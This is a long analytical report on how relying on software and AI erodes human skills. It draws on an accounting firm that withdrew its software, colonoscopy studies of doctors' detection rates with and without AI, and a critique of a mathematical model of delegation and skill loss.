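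These checks are plausible leading indicators, but this case does not establish that they work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say when the skills eroded, so it is unclear how much warning the checks would have given. The accountants may have stopped questioning the output years before they lost the ability to do the work, or at about the same time. The same signs would also appear in a firm whose staff had stopped practising a skill they would never need again, though AccComp's accountants still needed theirs because they were legally responsible for the reports.

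### How far one firm generalizes

The researchers studied AccComp because it had lost a skill, so the case can't show how common such losses are. If a hundred firms had withdrawn similar software and 99 had coped easily, a study of the remaining firm would have the same findings. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the erosion themselves, although their accounts agreed.

The researchers also presented the model to four practitioners at two other accounting companies. All four considered skill erosion a real concern and found the model useful. That suggests the explanation makes sense to people in the field, but it is not evidence that their own companies had lost skills. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow that organizations are usually reluctant to discuss their failures and that the team learned of this case from a passing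 remark.

Moving from rule-based software to modern AI adds further uncertainty. In the model, people rely on a system more when it is reliable, so an AI system that made frequent, obvious mistakes might keep its users more alert than AccComp's accountants were. This protection would weaken as AI improved. AccComp's software covered one narrow task, and its accountants went on practising the rest of their profession, whereas a general AI system can take over many related tasks at once. Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation, which people had long considered uniquely human.

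One finding probably does carry over to AI. AccComp's accountants could get a clear explanation of each calculation by pressing one key, but they rarely did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that knowing the explanations were there may even have encouraged people to rely on the software. So adding explanations to an AI system is unlikely, on its own, to preserve its users' skills.

### Whether the loss is reversible

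*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that companies replacing workers with AI use up human capability that is slow to build and hard to restore. AccComp's recovery is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, that such losses are permanent. Its accountants were managing fixed assets by hand again within about two years of the withdrawal. But nobody measured their skills before or after, so it isn't known whether they regained everything.

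The recovery also depended on expertise that had survived elsewhere. Carol still understood the work, and Sue had done it for years before the software arrived. The vendor sold its knowledge by the hour, the Chamber of Commerce ran courses, and the old client records were still accessible. An agency that is the only body doing its kind of work might have none of this outside help. A firm whose whole profession relied on the same system would also lack it, because the consultants and teachers would have lost the skill too. AccComp's experience suggests that one organization can recover while others still know how to do the work, but it offers little evidence about whether a whole profession could.

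Rohde also describes "capability masking", in which managers see plausible AI output and conclude that it has replaced human capability. AccComp's managers made nearly the opposite mistake. They removed the software partly because they assumed their accountants still had the skill. Managers can evidently make either mistake when the output is good, and an institution may be most at risk when it is confident about withdrawing a system.

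### What remains after an AI system is removed

The lost skill at AccComp is an example of what *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls capability debris, a loss of human judgement and expertise that persists after an organization removes an AI system. The test is whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system. The paper distinguishes this from procedural debris, a workflow that still relies on the system's output. AccComp had both, since its accountants had forgotten how to do some steps and its procedures left out another step that the software used to perform.

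Frimpong's test is clear, but an organization that first applies it after removing a system will find the problem too late to prevent it. The evidence for capability debris is also thin. Frimpong cites the AccComp study as support, but neither of the paper's own two cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, documents a loss of skill.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who lose access to AI and reports mixed results. Customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains during system outages, which suggests that the AI had taught them something. In an experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a task without AI three months later, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors had gained nothing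 on average. An employer that judged the juniors by their assisted drafts would have overestimated how much they had learned.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI assistant solved fewer problems than a comparison group and gave up more often. Riva and colleagues put the period of use at about ten minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget a skill. Lower motivation is a more likely explanation. Uneven dropout between the groups may also have exaggerated the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found that, after the AI was removed, people who had used it solved fewer logic puzzle items per minute than those who had not (3.42 against 3.86). But participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who used AI may already have been weaker at the puzzles.

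Output can also drop when AI is taken away even if no one has lost any skill. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without language models for four days. The participants underestimated how long tasks would take, put some off and accepted lower standards in their writing. One, a junior developer, admitted being unable to find a bug. The paper warns against reading these difficulties as skill loss, because people had organized their work around instant help. At AccComp, too, the withdrawal would have created much more manual work even for fully skilled accountants, so the missed allocations are stronger evidence of lost knowledge than the heavier workload.

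Almost all of this research measures individuals, and Riva and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly inferred the effects on organizations. They predict that teams will lose more during an outage if they have used shared AI tools instead of practicing or documenting what they know. AccComp's experience is consistent with that prediction, but testing it would require comparing several teams when the same system fails.

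## Colonoscopy clinics: measuring doctors without the AI

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants before the software arrived or after it left. Colonoscopy clinics are better placed to measure a loss of skill, because they routinely record how often doctors find polyps, which are growths in the large bowel that might turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps found. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the live video. Some clinics use the AI for only part of their work, so researchers can measure how well doctors do without it while it is still in service. The researchers' results so far conflict.

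### The adenoma detection rate

An adenoma is a type of polyp that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. The rate comes from routine work, so it requires no special test, and it is linked to patients' later outcomes. According to *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review of such measures, one large study found that each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between colonoscopies. In another, patients whose doctors had rates below 20% faced 10 to 12 times the risk of other patients. Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer*, found a similar link over a median of 17 years for a shorter examination of only the lower bowel.

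The rate also depends on who the patients are, which makes doctors and clinics hard to compare, as *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* points out. In the Polish study described below, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60 and 36% of older ones.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, Henry and East suggest that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. An AI system can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without making the inspection more thorough. If Henry and East are right, a rate recorded with the AI on may predict cancer risk less well than one recorded with it off.

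### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' results without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it in late 2021. The centres were in a randomized trial, and the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors could not choose when to use it. The study covered about three months on each side of the change and left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

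| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true decline could be slight or could exceed a third of the original rate. That uncertainty carries over into any mathematical model of skill loss fitted to the 6-point figure.

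If the usual link between adenoma detection and cancer holds, a 6-point drop in detection would raise the risk of interval cancer by about 20% for patients examined without the AI. But doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.063 per examination against 0.062). They may have missed mainly less dangerous adenomas, but the two groups combined had only about 90 advanced ones, which makes it hard to be sure.

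### What else changed in those months

Switching the AI on and off by date makes the last two rows of the table fairly comparable, because the same doctors worked in the same months. But the 6-point drop comes from comparing the first two rows, and nobody randomized which patients came before the AI and which came after. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomized.

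The later patients included more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised detection, and were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 barely changed the estimate, so these differences don't explain the drop, but unrecorded ones might. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

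Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier, more tired doctors might have found less. The counts cover only diagnostic work, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less, which weakens this objection. The suspension could still have affected the result if the patients from the waiting lists were less likely to have adenomas.

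Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. One would expect such a drop if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if doctors had begun to search less carefully and the AI made up for only part of this.

The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop was small enough to be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so the overall result depends heavily on a few people. Budzyń and colleagues warn that most of the doctors did too few examinations to be judged individually.

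Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead, which seems likely. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. If the cause was habit, a patient examined without AI would be no better off, but the clinic might be able to fix the problem much faster.

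In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading of the study. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may focus on other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if clinics fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating", which seems fair.

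### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. Their hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers matched patients from the two groups by age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation, leaving 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

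They tracked performance over time with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running total of how far results depart from a target. In a simplified version with a target of 25%, each examination that finds an adenoma subtracts 0.75 from the total, and each one that doesn't adds 0.25. If a doctor is exactly on target, the total ends up where it started.

| Detection rate | Adenoma found, per 100 examinations | None found | Change in running total |
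|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 70 | −5 |
| 25% | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | +5 |

A steady climb in the total is a warning and can reveal a small decline that monthly percentages would hide. But luck alone typically moves the total by about 4 over 100 examinations, so a 5-point decline doesn't stand out clearly until a doctor has done about 300.

The Japanese researchers drew two limits on the chart, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable performance, and checked the total every 50 examinations. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same study, reports that doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the AI was introduced improved in their unaided work. Those who started below 25% stayed between the two limits, so the analysis found neither clear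 improvement nor clear decline.

The improvement among the better doctors is stronger evidence than it first appears, because some of them will have been in that group partly through luck, and their results should have slipped a little afterwards. The weaker group's results should likewise have drifted upward, so its flat result is slightly less reassuring. The study had only about 44 unaided examinations per doctor over three years, which was enough to follow the two groups but not to tell whether a particular doctor was getting worse.

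The larger problem is that doctors could have improved for many reasons over the three years. They worked both with and without AI throughout, so there was no group that never used it. The better doctors might have improved even more without AI, and this study could not have detected that. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, notes that they come from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all the Polish doctors were highly experienced.

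Henry and East also noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found more of the dangerous growths without AI, including 31 invasive cancers against 16 with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause. This is plausible, but if matching left sicker patients in the rooms without AI, it may also have made unaided detection look better than it was.

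### Testing doctors after the AI has gone

The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers used a slightly different measure, the number of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory.

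Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided rate had changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a change between a loss of about 5 percentage points and a gain of about 2. A lasting loss as big as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

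Pedersen and colleagues point out that while researchers were measuring their unaided work, the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the effect may be real but fade once doctors stop using AI. A short-lived effect would be hard to detect with the Norwegian design. If an experienced doctor's detection rate was 6 percentage points lower for the first 20 examinations after the AI was removed and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would fall by only about 0.7 points.

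| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work measured | On days without AI | In rooms without AI | After AI was removed |
| Doctors still using AI at other times | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compared with | The three months before AI | The same doctors over three years | The phase before AI |
| Unaided detection | Fell | Held steady or improved | No significant change |
| Main doubt | Patients changed at the same time | Growing experience may hide a loss | Doctors may have recovered quickly |

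The three results could all be correct. Doctors might search less carefully in the first months of working with AI, adapt over the following years, and recover quickly if it is taken away. This is a guess, because no study has followed the same doctors through all three stages. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of the Polish study, the Norwegian trial and the conference report on the Japanese study, so the conflicting results don't come from rival groups. He told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy for it.

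Evidence on trainees is thinner still. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained without it. This counts against the worry about "never-skilling", but the study had only six doctors.

### Keeping some work free of AI

These studies were possible only because the clinics kept doing some colonoscopies without AI. The same measurement wasn't possible at a Melbourne hospital described in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) studied seven doctors there after AI became available for every planned procedure. The doctors decided when to use it, and nurses later estimated from memory how often each had done so. Two doctors had used it every time, leaving no unaided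 work to measure. Four had used it for at least half of their patients. Their reported detection rate rose from 29.0% to 41.9%, but it mixes aided and unaided examinations. The figures help to show what happens when a hospital makes AI available, but not whether anyone's unaided skill changed.

Doctors who choose when to use AI will probably choose differently for different patients, so recording which examinations used it would not have been enough. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are under 60, and doctors find adenomas at the Polish rates of 14.8% in younger patients and 35.6% in older ones. The clinic's overall rate is 25.2%. The clinic then buys an AI system, and doctors use it more often for older patients, so 80% of the people they examine without it are under 60. The unaided rate falls to 19.0%, a slightly larger drop than the Polish one, although nobody has lost any skill. If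 doctors instead used the AI more often for younger patients, the unaided rate could hide a real loss of skill. A rule that doctors can't influence, such as the Polish one based on dates, avoids this problem.

Even then, a clinic that measures only its own doctors' unaided work can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. It also needs to compare them with doctors who haven't started using AI. The Polish screening programme stopped nationally, so clinics without AI would have been through the same disruption. If their detection rate had also fallen by 6 points, AI would probably not have caused the drop. If it had fallen by 2, about 4 points could be attributed to AI. Doctors who haven't used AI get harder to find as more clinics adopt it, so it makes sense to start collecting the data early.

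Few clinics could measure such a drop alone. The Polish study used 1,443 unaided examinations to estimate a 6-point drop to within about 4.5 points. Detecting a 3-point drop with the same confidence would take about four times as many, or nearly 6,000, so clinics would have to pool their results or wait years for an answer.

Working without AI may also harm patients. In the Japanese study, doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients with AI and 32.4% without. At that difference, a clinic that did 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about eight people who would otherwise have had one found. The effect on their health is uncertain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, reports that many of the extra adenomas are very small and that no randomized trial has yet shown AI to reduce cancer cases or deaths. However, GI & Hepatology News'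 *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of American health records in which AI-assisted colonoscopy was associated with nearly half the interval cancer rate of earlier practice. That is another before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the Polish one, but if AI turns out to prevent cancers on a similar scale, it will be hard to justify withholding it from patients just to measure their doctors. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest simulation as one way for doctors to practise without AI. This would put no patients at risk, but doctors who know they are in a simulation may search more carefully than usual.

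## A mathematical model of delegation and skill loss, and its warning signs

The colonoscopy studies covered three years at most, and none shows what would happen if doctors handed over more of their work every year. A mathematical model can extend such short observations, provided its assumptions are sound. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how skill and delegation affect each other, and concludes that people's capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. If there is such a threshold, skills might recover more slowly from setbacks as they approach it, and an institution could watch for slower recovery as a warning sign.

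### Two equations

The model follows a group of people who can do tasks themselves or hand them to AI. Their capability, H, runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks they hand over. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, which make up a share 1 − D of the total. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on and when they are close to full competence. The learning rate α sets the overall speed, and the small number ε lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again. The second term represents forgetting. It grows with the forgetting rate β, the skill people still have, and the share of work they delegate, D.

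Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when they outperform it, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term is social pressure, which has strength δ and depends on the group's average delegation, D̄.

The equations form a loop like the one at the accounting firm, in which lost skill gives people more reason to delegate. As long as K is below 1, the loop has two stable states. People either keep full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no capability left. A tipping point separates these states, and the one the group ends in depends on where it starts.

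Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach the same two outcomes with different equations. Their model has only one stable skill level if delegation is fixed, and the two outcomes appear once people adjust their delegation to the results they see. The feedback loop therefore seems to matter more than the exact equations. They also prove that better AI increases the range of starting points that end in lost skill. But both models assume that people who keep practising eventually approach perfection and overtake the AI, so delegating always looks worse than practising in the long run. The comparison would be less clear where AI is better than any person will ever be.

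People who delegate one skill might also put the time they save into another. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. Total capability rose modestly when the AI was good at only one of the skills, but people lost both skills when the AI was good at both.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation in both skill and delegation. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Changing the learning, forgetting and social-pressure rates moved the steepest part of the fall, but it stayed between about K = 0.82 and K = 0.92.

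The 85% figure is puzzling because the equations keep the fully capable state stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to chance variation that pushes people past the tipping point early, but the starting position is probably at least as important. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their work. With the paper's baseline rates and K = 0.85, the printed equations put the tipping point at a capability of about 0.94 and delegation of about 9%. The group therefore starts past the tipping point and would slide into dependence even without random variation. In the supplementary material, by contrast, a group that starts at 0.95 and delegates 2% keeps nearly all its capability for every K below 1. The simulations also include a setting for how many kinds of task AI can do, which the printed equations omit, so the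 exact tipping point may differ. The 85% figure seems to describe one group of moderately skilled people who already use AI, and a group with stronger skills would have a higher threshold.

The figure would not be useful as an alarm either. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI models' scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. On this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. Exam scores are also weak evidence of whether an AI could run a licensing office, and Park and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds.

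### A simplified case

The first equation is easier to understand if delegation is fixed, for example by a rule about which cases go to the AI. Suppose the learning rate is 1 per year, the forgetting rate is 0.25 per year, and people can't relearn from nothing (ε = 0). Capability stops changing when learning equals forgetting, which happens at

H = 1 − 0.25D/(1 − D)

Suppose capability falls slightly below this level, for example because a few experienced caseworkers resign. The gap shrinks to about 37% of its original size in 1/(H(1 − D)) years, a measure of recovery time. The table's last column gives the stable skill level in Huang and Vishnoi's model for the same ratio of forgetting to learning.

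| Share delegated | Stable capability | Recovery time (years) | Stable skill, Huang and Vishnoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0 | No recovery | 0.50 |

In the simplified Park model, moving from 70% to 75% delegation doubles the recovery time, and at 80% people keep no skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, they keep half their skill at 80% and lose all of it only if they delegate everything. The results differ because the models treat forgetting differently. In the Park model, people who delegate everything lose the same percentage of their remaining skill in each period, while in Huang and Vishnoi's model that percentage shrinks as skill runs out. Both assumptions are plausible, so the 80% threshold comes from one equation and may not exist in any real office.

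### Slow recovery as a warning

The lengthening recovery times in the table are an example of critical slowing down. As a system approaches a threshold, the forces that restore it after a disturbance weaken, so it recovers more slowly. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that this slowing precedes sudden changes in many kinds of system, and Park and colleagues suggest monitoring people's skills for signs of it.

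Ordinary events disturb a system all the time, so slower recovery can be observed without disturbing it on purpose. If each disturbance takes longer to fade, each year's result will resemble the previous year's more closely, which means higher autocorrelation. The effects of successive disturbances also accumulate, so results vary more widely. Suppose chance events push the licensing office's average score on an unaided test up or down by about 2 points a year. With the recovery times in the table, raising delegation from 50% to 70% and then 75% would raise the correlation between one year's score and the next from 0.69 to 0.88 and then 0.94. The score's typical distance from its long-run level would grow from 2.8 points to 4.3 and then 5.8.

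Biologists have seen these signs in living systems. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) reports that laboratory yeast populations fluctuated more in size, and for longer, as they neared collapse. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predators to a lake over three years while monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

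### Why the warning can fail

In those experiments, researchers applied pressure gradually and had replicate populations or an undisturbed lake for comparison. An institution would lack these advantages, and the licensing office has only one short history. To distinguish a correlation of 0.69 from one of 0.88 with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need about 75 annual scores at each level of delegation. Testing more often would help little, because scores a week apart are almost the same. Even continuous measurement would take about 60 years at each level. An evaluator could compare many similar offices instead of waiting, but would then have to separate the effect of AI from other differences between them.

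Measurement error makes the problem worse. If each test includes only a few caseworkers, scores will vary by chance from year to year depending on who takes it, which lowers the measured autocorrelation and can hide a real rise.

The warning also depends on delegation rising slowly compared with the recovery time. An office that buys a new system can go from 50% to 85% delegation within months. In the simplified model, it would then start losing about 13 points of capability a year, with no earlier slowdown as a warning. A sudden budget cut could have a similar effect. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) conclude from a review of the research that some systems change abruptly without slowing down first, and others slow down without changing abruptly. The simplified model belongs to the second group because its capability declines smoothly to zero as delegation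 rises.

Studying only systems that collapsed can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Some systems collapse through bad luck, and a run of it just beforehand can look like slowing recovery. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. A researcher who looked for warning signs only in firms known to have lost a skill would make the same mistake.

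False alarms are common even when the data suit the method. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) describes a simulation in which a rule based on variance caught 90% of the systems approaching collapse but also flagged 49% of the systems that were not. If 10 of 200 licensing offices were approaching collapse, such a rule would flag 9 of them and about 93 of the other 190.

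Testing unaided work is usually a simpler way to detect skill loss than tracking recovery time. In the simplified model, by the time recovery has lengthened from 2.7 to 8 years, capability has already fallen from 0.75 to 0.42. An ordinary test would reveal a drop that large within days.

Slowing down would be more informative if it appeared while skills were still intact, which is possible in the full model. When people are near full capability, a temporary burst of extra delegation takes 1/(γ(1 − K)) time steps to fade. With the paper's baseline value of γ, this is 4 steps when K is 0.5, 13 when it is 0.85 and 40 when it is 0.95. An office could check its usage logs to see whether staff who relied heavily on AI during a busy month later returned to their earlier habits. This check is easy, but the pattern it looks for is only a deduction from the equations.

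### Four studies, one observation each

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate, β, from four earlier studies. From each, they took one figure for the fraction of skill lost and one for the time over which it was lost, then calculated β = −ln(1 − loss)/time.

| Skill | Loss | Time | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
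| Finding one's way without GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The formula has one adjustable number and is fitted to one observation, so it would fit any observation perfectly. It describes plain exponential decline, so the fit doesn't test the learning term, the loop or the threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

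They also lack a measurement of how fast people learn, although the results depend heavily on it. If the level of delegation D stays fixed, capability disappears once D reaches α/(α + β), where α is the learning rate and β is the forgetting rate. The calibration sets the learning rate at 1, which puts this point at 98% delegation for colonoscopy. The simulations use a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03, which puts it at about 63%.

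Even the forgetting rates have weaker support in the original studies than the table suggests. The colonoscopy figure comes from the Polish study, and the Japanese and Norwegian studies did not reproduce its result. The navigation figure is based on a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, and a correlation can't show how large a decline was.

The mathematics figure comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four sessions, students reviewed a topic, practised problems with or without GPT-4, and then took an exam without help. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. This is the average gap between the two groups across all four exams, but Park and colleagues treat it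 as skill lost over four sessions. At their fitted decay rate, the loss would reach 17% only after the fourth session, and the average gap would be about 11%.

The students were also consolidating new material, so they had probably failed to learn some of it rather than forgotten it. A second chatbot, which gave hints and withheld full solutions, almost eliminated the gap. This suggests the way an AI helps can matter as much as how often people use it. Each exam immediately followed practice, so the experiment couldn't show recovery, although Park and colleagues say the students with this chatbot "recovered fully".

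The flying figure appears to come from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, although Park and colleagues cite a different article from the same year. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator with various automatic systems switched off, and six of them (38%) failed to fly the published heading after an abandoned landing. Park and colleagues read this as a 38% loss of capability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do the task, but nobody had tested them earlier. With only 16 pilots, the true failure rate could be from about 15% to 65%. The rate also depends on the task, since only one of the 16 pilots had trouble tuning a navigation radio.

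Casner and colleagues' own conclusion is more useful for deciding what to monitor. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, remembering what came next and diagnosing faulty instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, which suggests that following along while the automation works may help preserve these skills. Hand-flying skills may also decline somewhat. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that the accuracy of their manual approaches differed between groups with different amounts of practice. If an office's skills behave similarly, its caseworkers might still fill in every form correctly after losing the ability to spot an unusual case.

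### School scores and the internet

The paper's main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores with only three adjustable parameters.

Most of that variation is probably between countries, since Finland scores far above Indonesia every time. A model with three shared parameters could hardly reproduce these differences unless it took each country's starting score as given. The rival models had to estimate their starting levels, and the paper's comparison penalizes them for it. The main model's value on the comparison measure is 521, and its rivals' are 541 and 547, where lower is better. Counting 15 starting scores as parameters would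 raise the main model's value to about 590.

Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation. It rose almost everywhere over these two decades, along with many other things that could affect schools. The average score across OECD countries fell 28 points, from 500 to 472, and 17 points of that drop came between the 2018 and 2022 tests, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues point out that the decline began before the pandemic and was steeper in countries with more internet use, but they accept that this doesn't establish a cause.

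In the fitted model, capability disappears at about 76% delegation. Sweden's internet adoption is 97%, so the model's strange prediction, taken literally, is also that Swedish pupils will slowly lose almost all their mathematical ability.

### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues recommend that institutions require people to do some tasks without AI. In their simulations at K = 0.9, capability ended at 0.305 when 20% of tasks were reserved for people and at 0.159 when none were. The paper describes this as "92% more capability", but both results are far below the starting level of about 0.8. The paper sets 0.5 as the minimum for a resilient group, and the simulated people reached it only when they did 40% of tasks themselves.

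The right amount of practice depends on which model is correct. The next table compares the simulations with the two fixed-delegation models from the previous table, assuming people delegate everything they are allowed to.

| Tasks done without AI | Park and colleagues' simulations | Simplified Park model | Huang and Vishnoi's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
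| 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In all three, more practice preserves more skill, but they differ on whether one day a week would leave people with half their skill or none. An institution therefore shouldn't adopt the 20% figure as a standard. It could start with some amount of unaided work, test its staff regularly, and increase the amount if their results declined.

The more the AI contributes, the more output an office loses on AI-free days. In the version of the licensing office that kept its skills, staff could make 18,000 decisions a year with AI and 10,000 without it. One AI-free day in five would reduce the total to 16,400, a loss of about 9%. Many offices could absorb that loss, though applicants would wait longer.

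What people practise matters too. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when instruments failed, possibly because their training repeated a few familiar failures. Caseworkers who spent every Friday on routine applications might similarly be no better prepared for a difficult one.

### Whether the loss is irreversible

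Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as almost impossible to leave, and write that a society that delegated for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. Their equations don't support this. In the supplementary material, they estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to reach a capability of 0.5. Solving the first equation with the same rates gives about 92 steps. The larger figure doesn't seem to account for people learning faster as their skill returns. Elsewhere in the paper, they put recovery at 28 to 78 steps, depending on how easily people can relearn from nothing.

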